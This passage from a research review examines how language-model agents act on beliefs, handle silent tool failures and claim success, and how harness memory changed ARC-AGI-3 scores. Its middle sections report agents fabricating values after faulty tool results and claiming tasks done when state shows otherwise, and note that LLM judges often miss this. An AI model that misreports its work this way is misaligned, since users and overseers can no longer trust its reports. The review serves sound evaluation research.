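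A probe identified the better action while the model preferred a worse one in 34 to 58% of grid situations, depending on the model, and in 40 to 44% of shopping situations. The model preferred the better action while the probe picked a worse one in under 2% of grid situations and 8 to 13% of shopping situations. In the grid, the probe identified the better action in nearly all the cases where the models made a bad move.

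A probe can find information that plays no part in a model's choice, so the probe results alone don't show that the models acted badly on a correct reading. When Luo and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction their probe had identified, the choices changed little. Steering worked better in a different direction, learned from how activations change when the values of actions change. It raised the smallest model's success on 100 grids from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's average shopping reward from 0.36 to 0.45. The method also replaced impossible grid moves with the legal move the probe rated best, which may explain part of the grid improvement.

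Reasoning before acting seems to narrow the gap between belief and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined tasks that all required an external tool. It compared how often models recognised the need for the tool but didn't call it with how often they called it without recognising the need. The two rates differed by 43 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and by 2 points for its reasoning version. Okcu and colleagues report a similar change in gpt-oss-20b over 3,194 moves in a fully visible grid. The belief-action gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

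That second result needs some caution because the probes located the agent less accurately after the reasoning than before it. A vaguer belief makes the possible actions look more alike, which can shrink the measured gap without improving the choice. The team also inferred the model's values from its choices, and those values predicted only 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%. In STOCKTAKE, the agents wrote out their reasoning every week and still ordered badly, so reasoning does not reliably close the gap in longer tasks.

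### When the agent has to go looking

In STOCKTAKE, new symptoms arrive every week whatever the agent does. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, April 2026), the agent has to search for information. It moves around a grid, learns what a cell contains only by entering it, and has to complete a set of tasks in an order it discovers along the way.

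Park and colleagues classify errors from the agent's moves alone, without rationales or probes. If no known task is ready, the agent should be exploring, and a move that brings it no closer to any unvisited cell is an *exploration error*. If the final goal is known and ready, a move that doesn't approach it is an *exploitation error*, a failure to use what the agent has learned. Circling through cells it has already visited can also count as an error. When exploring and completing a task would both be reasonable, a move that does neither counts as both kinds of error, so the method doesn't fully separate them.

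Across 13 models, exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. A one-sentence instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, while one to prioritise exploitation lowered it to 50%. This is nearly the opposite of STOCKTAKE's result, but differences between the tasks explain much of the contrast. An importer can place reasonable orders while ignoring the symptoms, but an agent cannot win if it never finds a required task on the map.

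An agent may make an exploration error without misreading the situation, since it may know which cells are unvisited and still move away from them. Park and colleagues also gave two models a running list of visited cells, unvisited cells and known tasks. Success rose from 52% to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 63% to 93% for GPT-4.1. The list only organised information the agent could already have collected from its observations, so much of the difficulty must have come from keeping track of the situation.

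Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found errors in both directions, as Deb and Krishnan did. Their agents had a fixed budget of noisy laboratory measurements to divide between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three of the five models spent most of it on repeat tests, and one relied too much on single readings in part of the experiment. Repeat testing became less common when the agents received a list of untried candidates, so they had apparently been running out of new ideas rather than being too cautious.

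### Giving the agent a belief

If misreading is the problem, a program that tracks the belief for the agent should help. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested their version in September 2026 with GPT-4o on the tiger problem. Without the tracker, the model opened a door after the first sound in all 40 runs, and it did the same when it had to describe its belief in words. Opening a door that early loses 6.5 on average, because it has an 85% chance of winning 10 and a 15% chance of losing 100. With the exact probabilities in its prompt, the model listened 1.45 more times on average, and its success rate rose from 80% to 95%.

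The benefit was less clear elsewhere. In a repeat of the tiger test with the same tracker, the model succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%). On a larger problem, finding vulnerable machines in a network of six, the tracker did not clearly improve the score. The model that described its belief in words had the highest average there, though the differences could be due to chance.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent query the tracker. In a simulated home, for example, the agent could request the possible locations of an egg and receive a list of places with their probabilities. Access to the tracker, together with a check for invalid actions, helped all three models tested, especially on tasks that were hard for the model. The tracker was also more useful than a plain memory of what the agent had already seen.

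That last comparison does not isolate the effect of better tracking, however, because Kumar and colleagues built the game's rules for placing objects into the tracker. In one task, the egg was in the garbage can, and the agent without the tracker used up its moves searching for it, partly in places where eggs never appear. The tracker ruled those places out from the start. The placement rules are the same kind of privileged information that STOCKTAKE's reference policy has.

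Another of their tests bears more directly on whether models can act on a belief. They made some hiding places much more likely than others and gave the agent a list of possible places, either with or without their probabilities. The final success rates were similar, but agents with the probabilities found objects sooner, so they evidently used the numbers to decide where to look first. But in the strategic games of Sobotka and colleagues, adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt did not consistently raise payoffs. Deciding which cupboard to open first is a simpler use of a probability than choosing a poker bet or placing an order that will arrive in three weeks.

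STOCKTAKE could test this directly if it gave its agents the reference policy's six beliefs every week. If DeepSeek and Grok still cost more than the floor, misreading the symptoms could not explain it.

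## What happens when the feedback reports success and the state disagrees?

STOCKTAKE's weekly reports are noisy, but an agent that knows about the noise can allow for it. A reply of "success" after something has gone wrong is harder to deal with, because nothing prompts the agent to look further. There are three cases to keep apart:

- A tool fails and reports the failure. For example, an agent asks a bank's account service for a balance and gets an error code.
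- A tool fails but appears to have worked. The service replies "ok" but returns only half of the transactions, and the agent adds them up.
- The tools work, but the agent never checks that the task is finished. In a case from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, a customer had repaid a loan and the bank had to release its claim on a title. The agent told the customer that the bank had released it, but had only asked another department to sign and send the release.

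The last case is a *false success*, an agent's claim that a task is done when the state shows that it is not. Bad data can also lead to a false success, even after the agent checks its work, if the check uses the same faulty tool. The cascading workflows in World of Workflows are a mixed case because the tool's reply is accurate about the agent's own edit but omits the other edits that this edit triggers.

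### Reported and unreported failures

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared the first two cases directly. They wrote questions that a model could answer only by calling a tool, such as what the balance of a fictional account was, and made every call fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated, without a warning, a value the data could not support, or if it gave a false reason for withholding a value.

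The main test used 688 questions and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the tool's status was "error", none of the responses were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the data was unusable, 45.3% of responses were dishonest if a "[REDACTED]" marker replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was garbled, and 3.5% if the tool's reply broke off before the value. The first two figures may overstate the harm, because repeating the marker or the garbled text as the answer counts as dishonest, though few readers would believe that a balance is "[REDACTED]".

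In these tests the model could have seen that the data was unusable, so Sethi and colleagues tried adding an instruction rather than more evidence. The model had to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, which gave it an accepted way to report a failure. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% of the total. But every call in the benchmark failed, so the result doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

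### Partial data

Missing rows are harder to notice than a garbled value. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied them in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* using *fault injection*, deliberately making a component fail at a chosen point. Their agents worked on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and each task had a second route to the right answer. The team injected nine types of fault, including time-outs, refused permissions and incomplete results, in 2,100 runs by four models.

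The share of runs that ended in "confident fabrication", a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. Fabrication was most common when the agent received incomplete results, occurring in 38.3% of those runs. When the system refused permission to read a file, the agent fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and admitted that it had no answer in 78.1%. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows. "Fabrication" is a slightly misleading word for this, since the agent had correctly added up the rows it had. The category may also include mistakes that agents would have made even if no fault had occurred.

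The fault types also differed in which tools they affected and whether a retry cleared them. In a further test on 27 tasks, Kaynar and colleagues held both constant and changed only the returned data. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after a partial result and in 16.0% after a refusal. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% and 33%).

Agents that invented answers usually went wrong when they first received the bad data, rather than after many failed attempts, when they were running out of steps. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed results, agents repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. Repeating the call did not remove these faults, so the agent needed to compare the result with another source.

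An instruction to report missing data and never make up a value lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but didn't lower it on incomplete results (38% before, 40% after), because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Written reasoning helped more. When the agents had to act without it, fabrication on incomplete results rose to 52%. Adding a second, stronger model as a supervisor, along with code that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool output, cut fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% on incomplete results. The supervisor stepped in only after an error message, and a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the data the agent received.

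### Claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured how often failing agents claim success. One set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" into a status field, and separate tests check the apps' databases, so claim and state can be compared without interpreting the agent's language. Of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent reported "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). Typically, the agent had read many records, changed nothing and declared the task complete.

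This is a share of failures, not of all runs. It covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two always write "success" when they finish. The agents ran on old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

The other set, from the simulated customer service benchmark tau2-bench, included newer models. Advani had to classify the agents' closing messages, using word patterns such as "successfully" and "I cannot". Of 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success and 44% with an admission of failure, and the rest were unclear. Human labels agreed with these classifications in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

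On tau2-bench, agents presented between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. On AppWorld, the range was 67% (LLaMA-3) to 89% (DeepSeekCoder). These figures come from different models, tasks and definitions of a claim, so they cannot be used to rank the models on one scale. Qwen's high rate shows that reasoning does not guarantee honesty. The model often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

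False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check it. Advani hypothesizes that this independent checking may explain the difference, but telecom was the only domain of this kind and had just 15 false successes.

Later studies found similar behaviour in other kinds of work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build and improve other agents, admissions of partial completion or failure were more reliable than claims of completion. The records contradicted nine reports,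 all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

A false claim of success can include accurate statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". However, the agent had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the requested pull request tracked.

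### Why language-model judges miss false success

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts on tau2-bench. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when some judges also received the full task specification.

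The judges relied on confident language. For three of them, Advani compared runs in which the agent claimed success in its closing message with runs in which it admitted failure. Regardless of the real outcome, these judges rated the first group as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score, 0.64, came from a judge that was not shown the closing message.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this is weak evidence against them. Every AppWorld run in the test had failed, and the score measured whether judges could tell false successes from admitted failures. A judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would score 0.5.

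A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled tau2-bench runs did better than the judges. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it was much less accurate in a domain it had not trained on. Comparing the final state with the expected one avoids the problem, but a company seldom has an expected end state for a live request.

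### Measuring before claiming

An agent can also check its own work before it makes a claim. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested this in computer-aided design, where the agent writes code that builds a mechanical part from a written specification. They define a silent failure as a valid part that the agent declares done although it misses at least one requirement. In each condition, four models attempted 13 tasks three times each, for a total of 156 attempts.

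In the simplest condition, the agent wrote the code once and received no feedback. In another, the harness built each version and returned its measurements, such as the radius and position of every hole. The harness did not accept "done" until the agent had seen measurements of its final version. The measurements did not include the target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification.

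These conditions differ in both the feedback and the rule about claims. To separate the effects of these two differences, Rodrigues and colleagues added a condition with the same measurements in which the agent could declare a new version done before seeing it measured.

| Condition | Silent failures (of 156) | Completion claims that were correct | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No measurements | 22 | 64% | 64% |
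| Measurements, no rule about claims | 14 | 68% | 64% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 5 | 96% | 78% |

Most of the improvement in claim accuracy came with the rule. The measurements provide new evidence, and the rule ensures that this evidence is about the version the agent delivers. The difference between 14 and 5 silent failures could narrowly be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the difference in claim accuracy could not. For two of the models, the runs in the last two conditions were three months apart, so other changes may have contributed. One bracket with an ambiguous specification accounted for many of the silent failures. Without it, the counts in the first and last rows were 16 and 2 of 144.

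The rule cannot make an agent act on what it sees. DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a bushing, a hollow cylinder, whose hole should have been 30 millimetres deep, but the measurements showed 15. The agent noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required depth, and still ended with "DONE".

In *StructAgent* (2026), the harness treats the agent's "done" as a proposal and checks the result itself. In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences, and the harness rejected its claim to be finished when it had filled in only eight.

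### Warnings and enforced checks

Other remedies act on each tool result as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns patterns in normal results from fault-free runs, for example that prices are positive. When a result breaks a pattern, the program attaches a warning that lists other tools that could do the same step. The agent still sees the result and may ignore the warning.

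Warnings that included a list of tools raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. The test used 80 workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool faults. In a later test, a warning without the list gave no measurable benefit, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. The agents could already call those tools, so the warnings helped by reminding them what they could do next, not by giving them evidence that something was wrong.

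*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes another benchmark in which warnings hardly helped. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Agents query a catalogue to find how many of its 400 records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a number, and an injected fault makes that number wrong every time.

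The fault isn't visible in a single wrong number, but extra queries can reveal it. Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples. The number that passed quality control and the number that did not should add up to 120. If the service ignores the quality filter, it returns 120 for both queries, and the sum is 240. Dip and colleagues' harness runs this kind of check automatically after each query.

They then tested a language-model judge with and without the results of the check. The harness either relayed the judge's verdict as advice or blocked the results the judge flagged. The table gives the percentage of faulted runs that ended in a wrong answer, averaged over seven models.

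| | Verdict as advice | Flagged results blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge without the check's results | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Judge with the check's results | 71.2 | 6.1 |

Unguarded agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Neither the new evidence nor the blocking helped much alone. The judge could not identify the wrong numbers without the check. The check let it flag most of them, but agents given the verdict as advice still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of flagged runs.

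With only a plain warning from the check, 70.1% of answers were wrong. When the prompt also said that the agent could answer "cannot be determined", the figure fell to 18.2%, but it ranged from 0 to 59% between models. The full system, SilentGuard, withholds any number that fails the check and accepts only a verified one as the answer, which reduced wrong answers to 1.7%. Three newer models in the GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 59 to 89% of runs without protection and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard.

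SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by not answering. Correct answers in faulted runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six types of fault that the team wrote after finishing the system, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some of these faults leave the sums consistent. In the SilentGuard tests, the agent had no other way to get the right number, which probably also explains why warnings worked better on ToolMaze, where the agent could switch to a different tool.

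A harness can also check an action before running it. The airline tools in tau2-bench will carry out a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures there left the database in a wrong state without any tool error. They added four small programs that read the relevant records and block changes that break a rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and by a similar amount when they repeated the test with new random seeds.

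These programs use rules and records that the agent already had access to, so they mainly enforce what it should have done. But the agent also learns the reason for each rejection, which may account for part of the gain. Almost all of the benefit came from the program that checks cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked one. The program that checks baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so enforced checks need testing too.

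### Are injected faults realistic?

Researchers can choose test faults that their own remedy handles well. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program detected about 80% of ToolMaze's silent faults in difficult workflows. When they injected faults modelled on a published list of real incidents, it detected about 46%. It caught 25 of 30 faults recognisable from structured values, such as an impossible number, but only 6 of 27 where the error was in plausible text.

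Real services do fail silently. Dip and colleagues sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 returned at least one misleading result with no error. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered search. The chemical compound database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 matches, about 691 times the correct number of 4,225. Some services also ignored a misspelled filter value or returned fewer records than requested. The team did not measure whether real services make the other errors they injected, such as combining conditions with "or" instead of "and".

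*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a study of commercial services from 27 vendors. In one search for people at companies of a certain size, the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 results and "vice_president" returned none, again without an error. Requests with wrong values failed silently in 44 of 61 cases when only a written description limited the values, and in none of 111 when the limits were in a form software could check. An intermediary service caught 110 of those 111 before they reached the vendor. The authors disclose their affiliation with the company that runs this service.

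They also gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models, with real services and no injected faults. In 94 runs the agent got an empty result because it used a term the service did not recognise. Agents tried a different term in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure.

Neither team measured how often agents meet silent failures in normal use, because both looked for requests likely to cause them. Dip and colleagues' agents gave wrong answers in 89.8% of runs on nine real APIs after the team changed a filter name in the documentation. With the correct documentation, they answered correctly 92.1% of the time. The frequency of silent failures matters because guarding against them means answering fewer questions. If a quarter of tasks had a silent fault, Dip and colleagues estimate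 that an unguarded agent would answer 90% of questions and get about 25% of those answers wrong, while SilentGuard would answer 67% and get about 3% of those wrong.

### Consequences for benchmark design

If a benchmark's tools always either work or report an error, an agent that believes every "success" can score as well as one that checks, and may score better because checking uses up steps. Li and colleagues argue in the SilentProbe paper that simulated tools cannot reveal this weakness, since a simulator built from documentation will not reproduce behaviour that the documentation omits. That is true of simulators built only from documentation, but a designer can add faults that researchers have measured in real services, as Dip and colleagues did with ignored filters.

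The fault also shows up only if the tasks lead agents to attempt forbidden actions. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark in which tools carry out such actions without returning an error. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, but its cooperative requests rarely gave agents a reason to break a rule. Only one of the five checks the team wrote for it blocked anything.

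Pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that falsely claims success and to one that admits failure, so the grader needs to record the agent's claim separately. It should also distinguish missing claims from wrong ones. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark that asks agents to state whether they succeeded, Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of 75 attempts. In 69 of those, it reached a limit on time or tool calls before it could report.

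Some runs should have no fault, because an agent can avoid every false claim by refusing to answer. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers in faulted runs fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks with no fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%.

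## How much does a score depend on what the agent remembers of its own past?

A harness can lose information after the agent has received it. A language model retains nothing between turns, so the harness has to resend the history each time. ThinkingBox's harness always sends the full history, but on a long task the history can exceed the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can process at once. A harness then has to drop or shorten part of it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, the same model scored 63% or nearly 100% depending on how the harness handled the history.

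### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions meant to track progress towards human-level AI, released the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. If the action sets something in motion, the agent receives a sequence of grids showing the movement. Nothing changes while the agent is thinking. A language model gets the grid as text, together with the current level.

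Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. It doesn't see its score, and the only sign of progress is reaching the next level. The designers also removed the hints that players of ordinary games rely on. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key, and green does not mean "go". Even the games' names are codes, such as "vc33". The agent has to work out the rules and the goal from how the grid responds to its actions.

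Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent on level 5 needs what it learned on levels 1 to 4.

The Foundation divides the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 *semi-private* games for testing commercial models, and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on different sets are not comparable. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one.

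### Scoring by number of actions

An agent that tries everything will sometimes win by luck, so the score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, let h be the number of actions a typical successful human player took on first seeing the game, and a the number the agent took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that matches the human figure on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck scores

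(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 2.25 / 15 = 15%.

If it had been as efficient as people on all three levels, it would have scored 40%, the most an agent can get for completing three of the five. An agent can therefore complete more than half of the levels and still score 15%. In official runs, the Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

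This score counts only moves in the game as actions, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes before each move without penalty. Forgetting a result can lower the score, because the agent may have to use more actions to get that result again.

The human figure is a high standard. The Foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

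### What the original harness kept

The Foundation gave every model the same short prompt, with instructions to win and to reply with an action. The prompt also included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." However, current models do most of their thinking before the reply, in reasoning that the user normally doesn't see. The harness discarded that reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model could see the earlier grids, its moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind those moves.

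The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called *rolling truncation*. A grid has 4,096 cells and takes up at least that many characters, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, and fewer if there were animations. People need about 50 actions to finish level 6 of the game vc33, so an agent playing as efficiently as a person could lose the history of the first five levels and the start of level 6 before finishing it.

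These two losses have different effects. Private reasoning contains no evidence about the game beyond what the agent has observed, so an ideal reasoner with the full record of grids and moves could work everything out again. A real model has to repeat the work on every turn, may reach a different conclusion, and no longer has its reasons for earlier moves. If it clicked on a blue square to test whether colour matters, the record contains only the click. Truncation removes the evidence itself, which the model can't recover by reasoning.

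Suppose 16 different rules could explain what a switch does, and each test eliminates half of those that remain. Four tests identify the rule. If the agent's history no longer includes the first two results, four rules are possible again and the agent has to repeat two tests. On a level that takes people 10 actions, using 12 lowers the score to 69%. A one-line note listing the rules already eliminated would have saved both actions, since an agent needs only the conclusions it can draw from its history, not every grid.

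In the xiangqi experiment of Chai and colleagues, two strong models performed well without seeing the board, but they did not have to work out the rules, and the harness kept supplying the moves played. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an old grid may be the only evidence for a rule the agent needs now.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning kept

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun of GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The company was puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple-looking puzzles, so it read some of the model's attempts. The model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

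They then kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next, and replaced truncation with *compaction*, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. With both changes, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens came largely from shorter thinking, because the model no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning on every turn. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

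Because the scoring formula squares efficiency, a tripled score can overstate the change in play. Completing the same levels as before with about 40% fewer actions on each would have been enough to produce the increase. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the gain came from efficiency and how much from completing more levels.

OpenAI also gives no separate score for each setting. The researchers say performance improved when they retained the reasoning and improved further when they added compaction, but they published scores only for runs with neither setting and runs with both. A 2×2 design like the one Chai and colleagues used would show how much each contributes. The length limit also changed slightly, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, though OpenAI points out that the two are nearly equal here because each character of a grid is usually one token.

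### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

OpenAI ran that test on its own model, using public games. In September 2026 the Foundation itself tested the next-generation model on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory handling (retained reasoning and compaction). The table shows the score and total cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

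| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The figures usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each harness's best score and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less every time, so its higher scores did not come from spending more on each run.

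More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. A researcher who had used only the Standard harness would have concluded that success at these games depends on thinking hard before each move. With its memory intact, the model did almost as well with reasoning switched off. (Scores so close to 100% leave little room for differences, so harder games might still show a benefit.)

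With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting reasons privately and loses that reasoning. Researchers could check this by comparing the length and content of the visible replies at the two settings.

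Astra kept its notes compact by inventing a shorthand for each game. In one game it recorded the positions of the on-screen controls as `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`. In another it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the time, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. These notes let the model rebuild much of its understanding on the next turn, but they did not fully replace the reasoning. If they had, the gap between the harnesses would have been much smaller.

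With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation now finds that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

### Should every model get the same harness?

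The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI presenting the 99.9% as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, when the benchmark's own software gave 62.7%. The Foundation also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The benchmark's games are small and always have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

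But the headline's contrast between harness and model is misleading, because neither figure measures the model alone. The Provider Adapter returns Astra's own earlier thoughts to it, in full or in summary, and gives it no tools, strategy or hints about the games. The 62.7% came from a harness too, which discards those thoughts.

OpenAI defends its settings by saying that they match how it trains its models and how people use them. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, both retain reasoning and summarise long conversations, so a harness that does neither tests the models in a setup that hardly anyone uses. OpenAI adds that this was not the first low score on a public benchmark to result from a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

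The human testers had no scratch pad and no computer to run code on, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Their action counts set the standard for the score, so a harness that erases the model's reasoning after every move takes away a kind of memory that the testers had.

The Foundation defends the Standard harness as a fair basis for comparing companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface, which provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. The Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. If each model used its provider's own memory system, a difference between two scores could come from the models or from the engineering around them. The Foundation also can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, whereas anyone can read the notes in the Standard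 harness to investigate why an agent failed.

The Foundation originally avoided special harnesses for a different reason. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses contain human insight into particular games and do not transfer to new ones. This is a good argument against hand-written strategies, but it has little force against retained reasoning and compaction, which companies built for general use and which raised Astra's score on games that OpenAI had not seen.

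The same interface can also affect models unequally. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the Foundation released on 4 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. Faisal gives no Provider Adapter score for it, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 97.72% without stating the harness. This is probably the Provider Adapter score, since that is what *Results* lists for the other two companies' models.

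| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable comes first with one harness and third with the other. With the Provider Adapter, all four models score within 2.5 points of each other, too close for the benchmark to distinguish them. The Standard harness still separates them by more than 30 points, which makes it more useful for ranking. But since all four can learn the games almost perfectly when their memory is intact, that ranking largely reflects how well each model works from its own notes. That information is useful when choosing a model for a system that discards reasoning. For most other purposes, the second column is closer to what the model will do.

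The Foundation has decided to publish both scores, each labelled with its harness. The results list shows Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, but readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from the models unless they know which harness each one used.

### Agents that keep their own records

Both harnesses drop the original history once it grows too long. Other teams store it outside the context window and let the agent consult it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track of the Foundation's 2026 competition with an agent that writes code to search a complete record of everything it has seen and done. Truncation and summaries require a person or program to decide in advance what will matter later, whereas an agent with a searchable record can decide when the question comes up, for instance by looking for every earlier turn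 on which a red block moved.

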